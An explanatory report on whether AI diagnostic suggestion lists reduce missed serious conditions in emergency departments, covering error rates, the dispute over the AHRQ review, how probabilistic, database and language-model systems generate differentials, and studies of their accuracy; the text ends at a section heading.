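# AI diagnostic suggestions in emergency medicine: do they reduce missed serious conditions?

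## What is a missed diagnosis in an emergency department, and where could suggestions help?

A diagnostic decision support system is software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician, who still decides. Someone enters the patient's age, symptoms and findings, and the software returns a suggestion list of possible diagnoses for that patient. Some recent systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read clinical notes and write an answer. In emergency medicine, the main hope is that a suggestion list will remind doctors of serious conditions they might otherwise miss. Emergency doctors sometimes send home a patient with a heart attack, a stroke or a torn aorta, or treat that patient for something else, because nobody thought of the real cause. How much a list can help depends on how often this happens and why.

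### One patient from triage to discharge

In *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) found 98 patients with acute aortic syndrome among 630,275 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments. In this condition, the wall of the body's largest artery tears or bleeds into itself. Doctors at first missed 16 of the 98 cases. One of the 16, a patient in their forties with chest pain, illustrates when in a visit a list of suggested diagnoses would appear. The published description is only a few lines long and omits when each test was done, so the order of steps here follows a Swiss trial of a decision support system, reported by Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*.

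At triage, a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency. At this point, staff know the patient's age and complaint, which fit many conditions, most of them harmless. In the Swiss trial, nurses entered only the age and complaint into the software before the doctor arrived.

The doctor then takes a history and examines the patient. In the Swedish case, the doctor learned that the pain had begun while the patient was defecating and found that the upper abdomen was tender. The doctor uses such facts to form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms and findings. Hautz and colleagues had doctors consult the software after the examination and before further tests.

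The timing matters because doctors choose tests based on the differential. To look for a heart attack, they use an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Neither test can show a torn aorta. That requires imaging, usually a CT scan, and a doctor who does not suspect a tear has little reason to order one. The Swedish patient's electrocardiogram showed no sign of reduced blood flow to the heart, and the troponin was normal. The working diagnosis was gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and the patient went home.

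The patient returned the same day because of the pain. Doctors now suspected a heart problem, and a CT scan showed an aortic dissection, a tear that lets blood flow between the layers of the vessel wall. The diagnosis had taken 23 hours. In the Swiss trial, a senior doctor discussed every case before discharge, and researchers contacted patients about two weeks later. Without this follow-up, a department may never learn of its mistake, particularly if the patient returns to a different hospital.

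### What counts as a miss

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, late or never made. The US National Academies' slightly wider definition, which Mahajan (2024) applies to emergency departments in *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care*, also includes a failure to explain the problem to the patient. The Swedish patient suffered an error under either definition, whether or not the first doctor could have done better.

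"Missed opportunity for diagnosis" is a stricter term than "diagnostic error". It means a point in care at which a clinician could reasonably have made the correct diagnosis sooner with the information available. Failing to diagnose a dissection that shows no sign on the first visit is an error but not a missed opportunity. Reviewers in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* applied this standard to 2,937 records from five children's emergency departments, all of which a computer search had flagged as suspicious. They found missed opportunities in 76, and more than half of those harmed the child. The stricter term is more useful for judging suggestion lists because the software has only the information already collected.

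Aortic dissection is also a cannot-miss diagnosis, a condition that clinicians must consider even when it is unlikely, because delay can kill or disable. Schönbeck and colleagues cite a 1 to 2% rise in mortality with each hour without treatment. *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare* reports one dissection for every 12,200 emergency visits, and one for every 980 patients with chest pain not explained by injury. An emergency physician would diagnose one every three or four years. It is hard to stay alert to something so rare, and scanning everyone with chest pain would mean hundreds of scans for each dissection found.

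Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives. The Swedish cases look like examples of it. In 7 of the 16 missed patients, the working diagnosis was a heart attack or the unstable angina that often precedes one. Of the 13 missed patients with a usable electrocardiogram, 7 had changes like those a heart attack produces, compared with 11 of 81 among patients diagnosed promptly. Doctors seem to have found a good explanation early and stopped looking. But they may have considered more diagnoses than they wrote in the chart. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian and colleagues, 2022), a review of 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found none that traced errors to particular biases of this kind. Premature closure plausibly explains many misses, but nobody has a good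 estimate of how many.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test, doctor or program correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. One French study in the AHRQ review followed 514 elderly patients with acute respiratory failure, 181 of whom had pneumonia. The emergency doctors' sensitivity for pneumonia was 0.86 and their specificity was 0.76, so they missed about 25 of the 181 cases and diagnosed pneumonia in about 80 of the 333 patients who did not have it. Doctors can always miss fewer cases by making the diagnosis more readily, but they will then also raise more false alarms.

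### How often it happens

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 7.1%). They put preventable harm of any severity at 2.0% of visits, serious harm (death or permanent disability) at 0.3%, and death alone at 0.2%. That would mean over 1,400 errors and about 50 deaths a year in a department with 25,000 visits, and more than 7 million errors and 250,000 deaths across the 130 million visits in the United States. These figures were published in December 2022, and the team issued errata and an addendum in August 2023.

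Fractures account for the most reported diagnostic errors, followed by stroke, heart attack, appendicitis and venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins, including those that travel to the lungs). But missed fractures seldom kill. Stroke causes the most serious harm when missed, followed by heart attack, aortic aneurysm and dissection, spinal cord compression or injury, and venous thromboembolism. Fifteen conditions account for 68% of all serious harm from these errors.

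The conditions rank differently again by miss rate, the share of patients with a condition whose diagnosis is missed. The rate is 1.5% for heart attack, about 17% for stroke, and between 10 and 28% for most of the other dangerous conditions high on the list. Emergency departments have become very good at catching heart attacks, but missed ones still do a lot of harm in total because heart attacks are common. The highest rate in the review, 56% for spinal abscess, may be unreliable because it comes from a study of US veterans that mixed clinic patients with emergency patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues excluded that study from their formal evidence for this reason.

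The overall rates drew much stronger criticism. They come from three hospital studies outside the United States, with 1,758 patients in total. The reviewers got the 5.7% error rate by combining a rate of 4.1% among patients a Spanish hospital sent home with a rate of 12.3% among patients a Swiss hospital admitted. The rates of harm and death come from 503 patients in Canada. Ten of them suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error, and one of those ten died of an aortic dissection.

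The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and its sister organisations objected to the review the day before it came out. In their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), they argued that an emergency diagnosis is often provisional by design. In their view, a doctor who rules out the dangerous causes and writes "chest pain" on the chart has done the job, even if a specialist later makes a more specific diagnosis. By that standard, the Swiss study, which compared emergency diagnoses with those at hospital discharge, measured disagreement rather than error. They added that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still had none. They also rejected the use of malpractice claims to establish the causes of errors, arguing that claimants' lawyers have a strong incentive to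 look for an individual's failing.

Their strongest point was about the death estimate, which rested on one death in 503 patients. The ordinary confidence interval around that figure runs from 0.005% to 1.1%. Across the United States, that is between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths a year, according to *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) in the college's magazine, ACEP Now. Newman-Toker and colleagues thought this interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a "plausible range" of 0.1 to 0.4%, which another ACEP Now article dismissed as an invented statistic.

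Emergency physicians were not the only critics. Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic error since 2005, had complained of "cherry picking" in his comments on the draft. Mark Graber, a peer reviewer who has worked in the field for about as long, was more forgiving. He said that there are few good studies and that the review team had been open about which ones they used.

Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied for the review team that they had not meant to single out emergency physicians, that error rates in other parts of medicine are very similar, and that a rate of "just 5.7 percent" under such conditions reflects the doctors' skill. They granted that the literature is imperfect, but argued for action because error rates vary between diseases, symptoms and hospitals, which suggests that the worse performers could improve. In Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic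 Error Rates*, the team defended the death rate, saying that two independent studies support a rate of 0.2 to 0.3% and that the figure also fits autopsy findings on deaths from misdiagnosis. This defense is limited because it again relies heavily on the Swiss study, which had 8 deaths among 93 misdiagnosed patients. Susan Peterson, an emergency physician and co-author of the review, told reporters that the lack of American studies was "a huge gap in the literature", according to Advisory Board (2022).

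The critics seem right about the national death toll, because one death cannot support an estimate of 250,000. This does not mean that misses are rare, and two later studies help show where they occur.

In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to study 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions. In 4.5% of them, the patient had gone home from an emergency department in the previous nine days. Subtracting the visits expected by coincidence lowered the rate to 3.2%, and it ranged from 2.1% for bleeding within the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. These rates are mostly well below those in the AHRQ review. But the method counts only patients whom a department sent home, so it would exclude cases like 14 of the 16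 missed patients in Sweden, who had been admitted to hospital under the wrong diagnosis. It also leaves out anyone who returned within a day, as the patient with "gastritis" did.

*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to the complaint about provisional diagnoses. The study compared emergency and discharge diagnoses for 515 patients at another Swiss hospital, and did not count a change against the emergency doctors if nobody could reasonably have identified the condition at the time. It still found a wrong, missed or late diagnosis in 10.1% of patients, not far from the disputed 12.3%. Both figures are Swiss, so this study does not answer the objection about training. A serious-harm rate of 0.3% of visits is usable as a working figure, but the true rate could be several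 times lower or higher.

### Which misses a list can reach

Newman-Toker and colleagues report that failures of clinical judgement played a part in 89% of malpractice claims over emergency diagnoses. "Judgement" is a broad category, and suggestion lists may not help with all of it. A smaller study in their review sorted 615 contributing causes behind 214 errors that hospital staff had reported. Failing to verify information made up 21% of the causes, faulty processing of information 16%, faulty gathering of it 10%, and lack of knowledge 5%. Most of the rest lay outside the doctor's reasoning, including inefficient procedures, heavy workload, bad handovers, and patients who could not give a clear history. In 25% of British incident reports, staff had responded wrongly to a scan or test result they already had.

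A list of suggested diagnoses can help directly when the relevant facts are on the chart but the doctor has not connected them with the right condition. This covers errors caused by missing knowledge and some caused by faulty processing. A list cannot supply a history that nobody took, correct a misread scan, or follow up a result that arrives after the patient has left.

Some of the veterans with spinal abscess had more than one of these causes. Of the 66 whom doctors misdiagnosed, 60 had warning signs that the doctor did not find or did not act on properly. Seventeen missed a follow-up appointment, 11 waited too long for someone to deal with a test result, and 5 had an MRI scan that the radiologist misread. A list of suggested diagnoses might still help with the first group, since a doctor who sees "spinal abscess" on it may go back and ask about fever or injected drugs.

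Some patients show very few signs that could put the right diagnosis on a list of suggestions. Another of the missed Swedish cases was a person in their eighties who had fallen and lain on the floor for a long time. The patient reported no pain, and a blood marker of inflammation was very high. The doctors reasonably diagnosed a severe urinary infection. The dissection was found 71 hours later, when a new heart rhythm disturbance led to an ultrasound scan of the heart.

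None of these tallies counts the cases in which the doctor never considered the condition. Jansen Klomp, Brandon Bravo Bruinsma and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections*, came closer by checking the first differential diagnosis recorded for 200 consecutive patients with aortic dissection at a Dutch hospital between 1998 and 2008. Dissection was absent from it in 31% of cases. Doctors were less likely to list it for women and for patients without back pain. The 31% is not the share of diagnoses missed, because a test sometimes reveals a dissection when the doctor suspects something else. In 10 of the 82 Swedish patients whom doctors diagnosed on the first visit, the working diagnosis was another condition, and a CT scan revealed the dissection.

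### The chain from list to patient

A suggestion list can prevent harm to a patient only if it includes a condition the clinician had not considered. The clinician must then act on the suggestion, usually by ordering a test, and the test must find the condition early enough for treatment to make a difference.

Each link can fail separately. In the AHRQ review, an atypical presentation was the strongest and most consistent predictor of a missed diagnosis, and symptoms that mislead a doctor may well produce a misleading list of suggestions too. A system's hit rate on textbook cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the second link will hold. At the third link, clinicians may pass over a correct suggestion, or they may follow a wrong one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

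The fourth link looks strong for detecting dissection. Schönbeck and colleagues applied a simple risk score and a D-dimer blood test to the 59 patients with enough data, and the combination would have indicated a CT scan for 55 of them. Whether earlier detection saves lives is less clear. In the Dutch study, patients with the more dangerous type of dissection reached surgery after a median of 1.8 hours if the first differential included the condition and 10.1 hours if it did not. Across the whole group, however, 30-day mortality was 23.4% when the condition was included and 25.5% when it was not, a difference well within chance. Two hundred patients are too few to exclude a real benefit, and people who died before they were diagnosed may be missing from the records.

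A worked example shows how the links combine. Take 10,000 emergency visits and the AHRQ review's rate of 0.3%, which gives 30 serious harms from diagnostic error. Suppose that in half of these the clinician had not considered the condition (0.5), that the list includes it in 85% of those cases (0.85), that the clinician acts on it half the time (0.5), and that the test then finds it in time in 80% (0.8). These four probabilities are invented for illustration; no study has measured them together. Each applies only to the patients left over from the step before, so they multiply:

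30 × 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 5.1

The list prevents about 5 of the 30 harms, before subtracting any it causes through needless tests or wrong suggestions. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.7% for the rate of serious harm, and across that range the same calculation gives between 2 and 12 harms prevented.

On these numbers, better software would add little, since a list that always included the right condition would prevent 6 harms instead of 5. If clinicians acted on every correct suggestion, the existing list would prevent 10. Neither change would help the 15 patients whose doctor had already thought of the condition.

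## How do AI systems produce a list of possible diagnoses?

The oldest diagnostic decision support systems use statistics to calculate a probability for each disease. Commercial tools such as Isabel Pro, the software in the Swiss trial, match the patient's symptoms against a database of diseases. LLMs read the notes and write a list of possible diagnoses. Some newer systems, known as agents, also choose which test to do next.

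### Calculating probabilities

In 1959 Robert Ledley, a dentist who had also trained in physics, and the radiologist Lee Lusted published *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis* in the journal Science. They argued that logic and probability could describe how doctors reason, and that computers could help with the arithmetic. Their method relies on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The program needs to know how common each disease is among similar patients, and how often each disease produces the finding in question. For a disease D and a finding F:

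P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the diseases considered

This table uses the example of a patient who reports chest pain that began suddenly and feels like tearing. At the rate given earlier, one dissection per 980 patients with chest pain, 98,000 patients would include 100 with a dissection. The other numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Patients among 98,000 | Probability before | Share with sudden tearing pain | Patients with both | Probability after |
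|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5,000 | 5.1% | 3% | 150 | 7.3% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2% | 20 | 1.0% |
| Aortic dissection | 100 | 0.1% | 40% | 40 | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 91,900 | 93.8% | 2% | 1,838 | 89.7% |

Of the 2,048 patients with this kind of pain, 40 have a dissection, so the probability of dissection is 2.0%. That is 19 times what it was before, and dissection now ranks above pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). It is still much less likely than a heart attack, because a very rare condition remains fairly unlikely even when there is strong evidence for it.

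The program can repeat the calculation for the next finding. Suppose the patient's blood pressure differs sharply between the two arms, which happens in 30% of dissections and 3% of other cases. The probability of dissection then rises to 17%. But this step assumes that the two findings occur independently among patients with the same disease. If, among those patients, the ones with tearing pain are more likely to have unequal blood pressures, the program counts some of the evidence twice and 17% is too high. Early programs usually made this assumption anyway, because twenty yes-or-no findings have over a million combinations and nobody could collect statistics on all of them.

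Anyone can check the numbers in such a program and see why a disease ranks where it does. But somebody has to supply all those numbers, and a disease missing from the program can never appear on the list. The method therefore worked best on narrow problems. In the early 1970s, a team in Leeds led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal used it to choose among a handful of causes of acute abdominal pain.

### Matching symptoms against a database

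A general-purpose program has to cover far more diseases than that. Modern diagnosis generators compare what the doctor enters with large databases of diagnoses, according to *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023), the protocol for the Swiss trial. Some still use Bayesian probabilities, while others use text mining, which looks for similarities between pieces of text.

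With Isabel Pro, the doctor enters the patient's characteristics and types the key symptoms in ordinary words. Getting a list takes less than a minute. A typical text-mining program first recognises the medical terms in the entry, including synonyms, so "breathless" and "dyspnoea" count as the same symptom. It then compares the terms with a stored description of each disease, drops diseases that do not fit the patient's age or sex, and sorts the rest by how well they match.

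A disease can match a patient's case well and still be unlikely. If the program gives little weight to how common diseases are, a rare one that fits perfectly can rank above a common one that fits less well. This ranking can remind a doctor of a disease they might have overlooked, but it can also lead to unnecessary tests. Marcin and colleagues warn that suggesting rare diseases for patients with common symptoms may lead to extensive and expensive testing.

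The list also depends on which symptoms the doctor considers important enough to enter. A doctor who already believes a patient has gastritis will probably enter the stomach symptoms, and the program will return mostly stomach diseases.

### Writing a list from the notes

An LLM can work from the full notes, so nobody has to pick out the key symptoms. The software sends the model the notes and an instruction, such as to list the ten most likely diagnoses in order. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on the notes, the instruction and what it has written so far, and the software selects one. Many recent models write out lengthy reasoning before giving the list.

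The model has learned from its training text which diseases tend to go with which descriptions, but it does not look up disease frequencies in a table like the one above. If it writes "aortic dissection, 5%", it generated the 5% the same way it generated the words. Running the same notes twice may produce different lists. The model's explanation also doesn't settle why a disease ranked high, because it may leave out the findings that affected the ranking, as Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*.

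LLMs can use details that are hard to enter as a list of symptoms, such as the order of events or a symptom that has since gone away. They can also work with very little information. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases at three points between triage and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

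A model that uses everything in the notes can also be misled by irrelevant details. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on an experiment with real emergency records from two American hospitals. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models which to see first. Adding one stigmatising detail to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. The experiment tested prioritisation rather than diagnosis, but such details could also distort a list of diagnoses drawn from the same notes.

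### How the input changes the list

The diagnoses an AI system suggests depend heavily on the information it is given. In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure arrives with chest pain. She tells the triage nurse that the pain started suddenly while she was lifting a suitcase, and that her left leg went numb for ten minutes in the taxi. The nurse writes this down, but by the time the doctor sees her, the leg is normal, and she is sweating and nauseated. She has an aortic dissection, which briefly cut off the blood supply to her leg.

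The doctor suspects a heart attack and types "chest pain, sweating, nausea" into a database program. All three symptoms fit a heart attack well, so it is likely to come first, followed by angina and perhaps pulmonary embolism. Aortic dissection may be further down, because its description also includes chest pain. If the doctor adds "sudden onset" and "leg numbness", few diseases match all five findings, and dissection should move to or near the top. Dissection was in the database from the start, but the doctor had to recognise that the numb leg mattered and enter it.

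If the software sends an LLM both the nurse's note and the doctor's note, the input includes the numb leg without anyone having to select it, and the LLM would probably put dissection high on its list. If the software sends only the doctor's note, which reads "likely heart attack, awaiting troponin", the input omits the numb leg but includes the doctor's suspected diagnosis. The LLM will then probably list a heart attack first, which the doctor may mistake for an independent second opinion. Neither design could use what happened in the taxi if the nurse had never asked about it.

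### Agents that choose the next test

An agent can try to fill such gaps. It starts with a brief history, then repeatedly chooses a question or a test, reads the result and revises its list until it settles on a diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one LLM plays five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks for consistency. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

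In results Microsoft published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from a medical journal, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22%, or 36% with textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

All of this was simulated, with a second LLM holding the case file, releasing findings when asked, and making up plausible results for tests not in the file. The hospital cases are also closer in form to discharge summaries than to notes written mid-visit, according to the benchmark's website, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. Someone writing a discharge summary usually knows the diagnosis and may choose which findings to include based on it. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel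 Deaconess.

#### Decision2Care

Decision2Care, which Bao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, consists of a decision model, which answers questions with probabilities, and a controller, which applies fixed rules to the answers. It writes no text when it makes a decision. For some questions, the model divides its probability among a menu of options, such as the possible next steps. For others, it gives the probability that a statement is true, for example that the patient should have a particular blood test now. The controller takes the most probable next step and orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. Because the threshold applies to the need for the test, a disease that is much less likely than 50% can still justify one.

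After each step, the researchers could also ask the model for a differential diagnosis covering 12 diseases and "other". One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal. Given only the history, the model put the probability of cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, at 0.89, even though the gallbladder had been removed. The probability of pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, was 0.05. It rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan. Because the system stores every probability, a reviewer can see when the model's estimates changed.

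Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 patients admitted through the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly (95% confidence interval 83.6 to 89.2%). An LLM agent called MIRA-v2 scored between 86.1 and 91.7%, depending on which of three LLMs it used. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, compared with more than 90 for MIRA-v2, and cost $1.31 to run on all 546 cases. In an earlier study, four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 of these admissions. Decision2Care scored 84.6% when the researchers weighted its results to the same mix of diseases.

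The average is a poor guide to performance on cannot-miss diagnoses because five abdominal conditions account for 450 of the 546 patients. Decision2Care was nearly perfect on the largest group, the 148 patients with appendicitis. It also correctly diagnosed all 9 patients with meningitis, and was 92% accurate over repeated runs on 15 patients with pulmonary embolism. But it got only 9 of 13 heart attacks right and 3 of 7 subarachnoid haemorrhages, a type of bleeding around the brain. These groups are too small for firm conclusions. Aortic dissection was not among the 12 diseases, so it could appear only as "other" on the running differential.

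The correct condition can be on the list even when the final diagnosis is wrong. For 11 of the 12 diseases, it was among the first five entries of the final differential at least 85.7% of the time. This result is more relevant than the accuracy of the final diagnosis for a doctor who wants a reminder of conditions to consider.

The researchers also removed or changed information to see what the diagnoses depended on. Without the patient's history, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. Without the results of two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, it fell by 54 percentage points among the pancreatitis patients who had been tested. When Bao and colleagues kept only the half of cases in which the system was most confident, it was right in 265 of 269. Each of the four errors came from the wording or content of a single imaging report. In one, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible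 with acute cholecystitis", and the system gave that diagnosis although the patient had pancreatitis.

These tests used old records of admitted patients, each of whom had one of the 12 diseases. They cannot show how the system would handle the much larger number of patients who go home, most of whom have nothing dangerous. The system also retrieved results that were already on file. A doctor had already ordered the chest scan that revealed the pulmonary embolism, but in the patients who matter most here, no doctor thought to order one.

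### Design choices that affect safety

Two hospitals could use the same software and get very different results, depending on how they fit it into a visit.

Doctors, triage nurses or software can supply the patient's data. Doctors can enter the findings from their own examination, but typing takes time and they may leave out findings that do not fit the diagnosis they suspect. A triage nurse can enter data earlier, but less information is available then. Software that reads the electronic record needs no typing and can pick up a colleague's observations. However, it also picks up old diagnostic labels and mistakes, and it may run before the doctor has written anything down. According to Marcin and colleagues, earlier diagnostic software disappointed partly because it integrated poorly with hospital systems, had poor accuracy and was viewed negatively by doctors.

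The hospital must also decide whether the list appears automatically or only when a doctor asks for it. A puzzled doctor has reason to ask, but premature closure happens when doctors are not puzzled and so have little reason to. The Swiss trial dealt with this by telling doctors to consult Isabel Pro at least once per patient and having study nurses remind them. An automatic list reaches confident doctors, but it also appears for every patient with an obvious, minor problem, so doctors may stop reading it. A system as fast as Decision2Care could update the list after each result and alert the doctor only when a dangerous condition becomes more likely.

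The effect of an AI system's list depends on when the doctor sees it. Seeing the list before forming a view can lead the doctor to consider more conditions from the start, but a wrong first entry may bias the whole examination. If the doctor writes down a differential diagnosis first, the list serves as a check on it, although the doctor may by then be reluctant to revise it. A later section covers experiments on this.

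The length of the list also affects whether a serious condition appears on it. In the chest pain example, dissection ranks third among the named conditions before the patient mentions tearing pain and second afterwards. A real list would divide "everything else" into many separate diseases, including common ones such as muscle strain and acid reflux. Several of these would probably rank above dissection. A list of three, like the one MAI-DxO keeps, could therefore easily omit dissection, while a list of thirty would almost certainly include it, along with many conditions the patient does not have.

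One way around this is to rank conditions by the harm of missing them as well as by their probability. Ledley and Lusted proposed weighing probabilities against the value of different outcomes when choosing a treatment, and the same idea works for a list of diagnoses. Suppose that missing a dissection does 100 times as much harm as missing a typical condition in the "everything else" row. Multiplying probability by harm gives dissection a score of 2.0 × 100 = 200, against 89.7 for everything else combined, so dissection belongs near the top even at 2%. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss one condition than another.

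A simpler option is to show a separate list of cannot-miss diagnoses beside the main one. If the list is the same for everyone with chest pain, it amounts to a checklist, and doctors will soon memorize it. If it varies with the patient, the software needs a probability cutoff. With a cutoff of 1%, a patient's mention of tearing pain would add dissection to the list but remove pulmonary embolism, because the probability of embolism would fall from 1.02% to 0.98%.

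## How often do the systems themselves miss a serious condition?

The earlier worked example guessed that a suggestion list includes the overlooked condition 85% of the time. In studies that tested this ability, AI systems named the right condition for between about half and more than 90% of emergency patients. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the system had to do, how much information it received and how the researchers scored it.

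Every such test needs a reference diagnosis, which the researchers treat as correct and usually take from the hospital's later records. Most studies then report the share of patients for whom the system named that diagnosis, so a missed throat infection counts as much as a missed heart attack. The dangerous-miss rate is more useful here because it is the share of patients with a time-critical condition whose submitted diagnosis misses that condition. Only one of the studies below measured it.

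### Second opinions on 76 patients

The best-known test is the one at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, mentioned earlier. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, with two attending physicians (fully trained specialists). Each model and physician suggested up to five diagnoses for each of 76 emergency patients. They did this three times per patient, using only the records available at triage, then after the emergency doctor's assessment, and then on admission to a ward or intensive care.

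An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in more detail, though it covered 79 patients, so its results differ slightly. The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period. The triage record contained the complaint, the nurse's note, the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. The second record added the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, along with blood results and imaging reports. Two internal medicine specialists read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the reference diagnosis.

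The same two specialists then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had put every list into the same format to hide whether it came from a person or a model. When asked to guess, one specialist answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

A list of diagnoses counted as correct if it included the reference diagnosis, or something very close to it, in any position. At triage, o1's list was correct for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. After the emergency doctor's assessment, o1 scored 72.4% and the physicians 61.8% and 52.6%. On admission, o1 scored 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

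o1's list left out the right diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients at triage and for 14 on admission. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many of those patients had a dangerous condition. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made a similar complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Xing argued that without an analysis of where the model fails, nobody knows whether its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or those with atypical symptoms. In the same collection, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release, which described the model as beating doctors at emergency room decisions when it had only given a second opinion on paper.

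Brodeur and colleagues call their emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do first. The test used only text, so it left out what a doctor learns from looking at the patient. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

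The choice of patients matters even more for missed conditions, because all 76 had been admitted to the hospital. The study would have left out a patient with a dissection who was sent home with a diagnosis of gastritis.

### Cannot-miss diagnoses in written cases

Brodeur and colleagues measured cannot-miss diagnoses only in a separate experiment with vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test clinicians or software. They gave o1-preview, an early release of o1, the triage information from 18 teaching cases. Each case had a list of conditions that a doctor should consider. Three internists had checked those lists for a previous study.

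In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of the cannot-miss conditions. A median below 100% across 18 cases means that the model left out at least one such condition in at least 9 of them. In about a quarter of the cases, it named 62% or fewer. Its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, attending physicians or doctors in training, though 18 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Still, this is the paper's only experiment that directly tests whether the model lists the conditions a doctor must not miss, which is the purpose of a safety list. The paper lists this result among its limitations.

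*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique published under the name allenlimd, argues that the model's lead over physicians was largest where the scoring gave points for correct items and deducted none for wrong ones. In one published case, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". The model's first diagnosis was right in 66.3% of 101 published cases, and its top ten included the right one in 81.2%.

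This criticism has less force for the 76 emergency patients, because each list was limited to five diagnoses. (The critic also misreads the 67.1% as the share of patients for whom o1 ranked the right diagnosis first.) Naming extra conditions is also part of the purpose of a suggestion list. A doctor who has forgotten about dissection benefits from seeing it, even in fourth place. The extra entries also lead to more tests and false alarms, which a later section covers.

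*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for early lists of possible diagnoses. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from an online medical manual. Each case unfolded in stages, from the first differential diagnosis to treatment. With all the information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Failure rates on the early differentials often exceeded 80%.

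The scoring explains much of the contrast. The models had to select every condition that applied, and an answer failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one, so a list with five of six correct conditions would fail. The models' average accuracy over all types of question was between 81 and 90%, and they scored only about 8 points lower on differential questions than on questions about which tests to order. Most of the failed lists were therefore probably close to right, and an 80% failure rate under this scoring does not mean an 80% chance of missing something dangerous.

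Rao and colleagues interpret the weak differentials as a tendency to settle on one answer too early, which in a doctor would be called premature closure. The experiment does not show this directly, because a list failed if it included a wrong option as well as if it missed a right one. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not test any doctors. Their study does establish that a model can be excellent at naming the disease once the results are in and noticeably worse at listing the possibilities beforehand, which is what a suggestion list has to do.

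### When the software has to ask for each result
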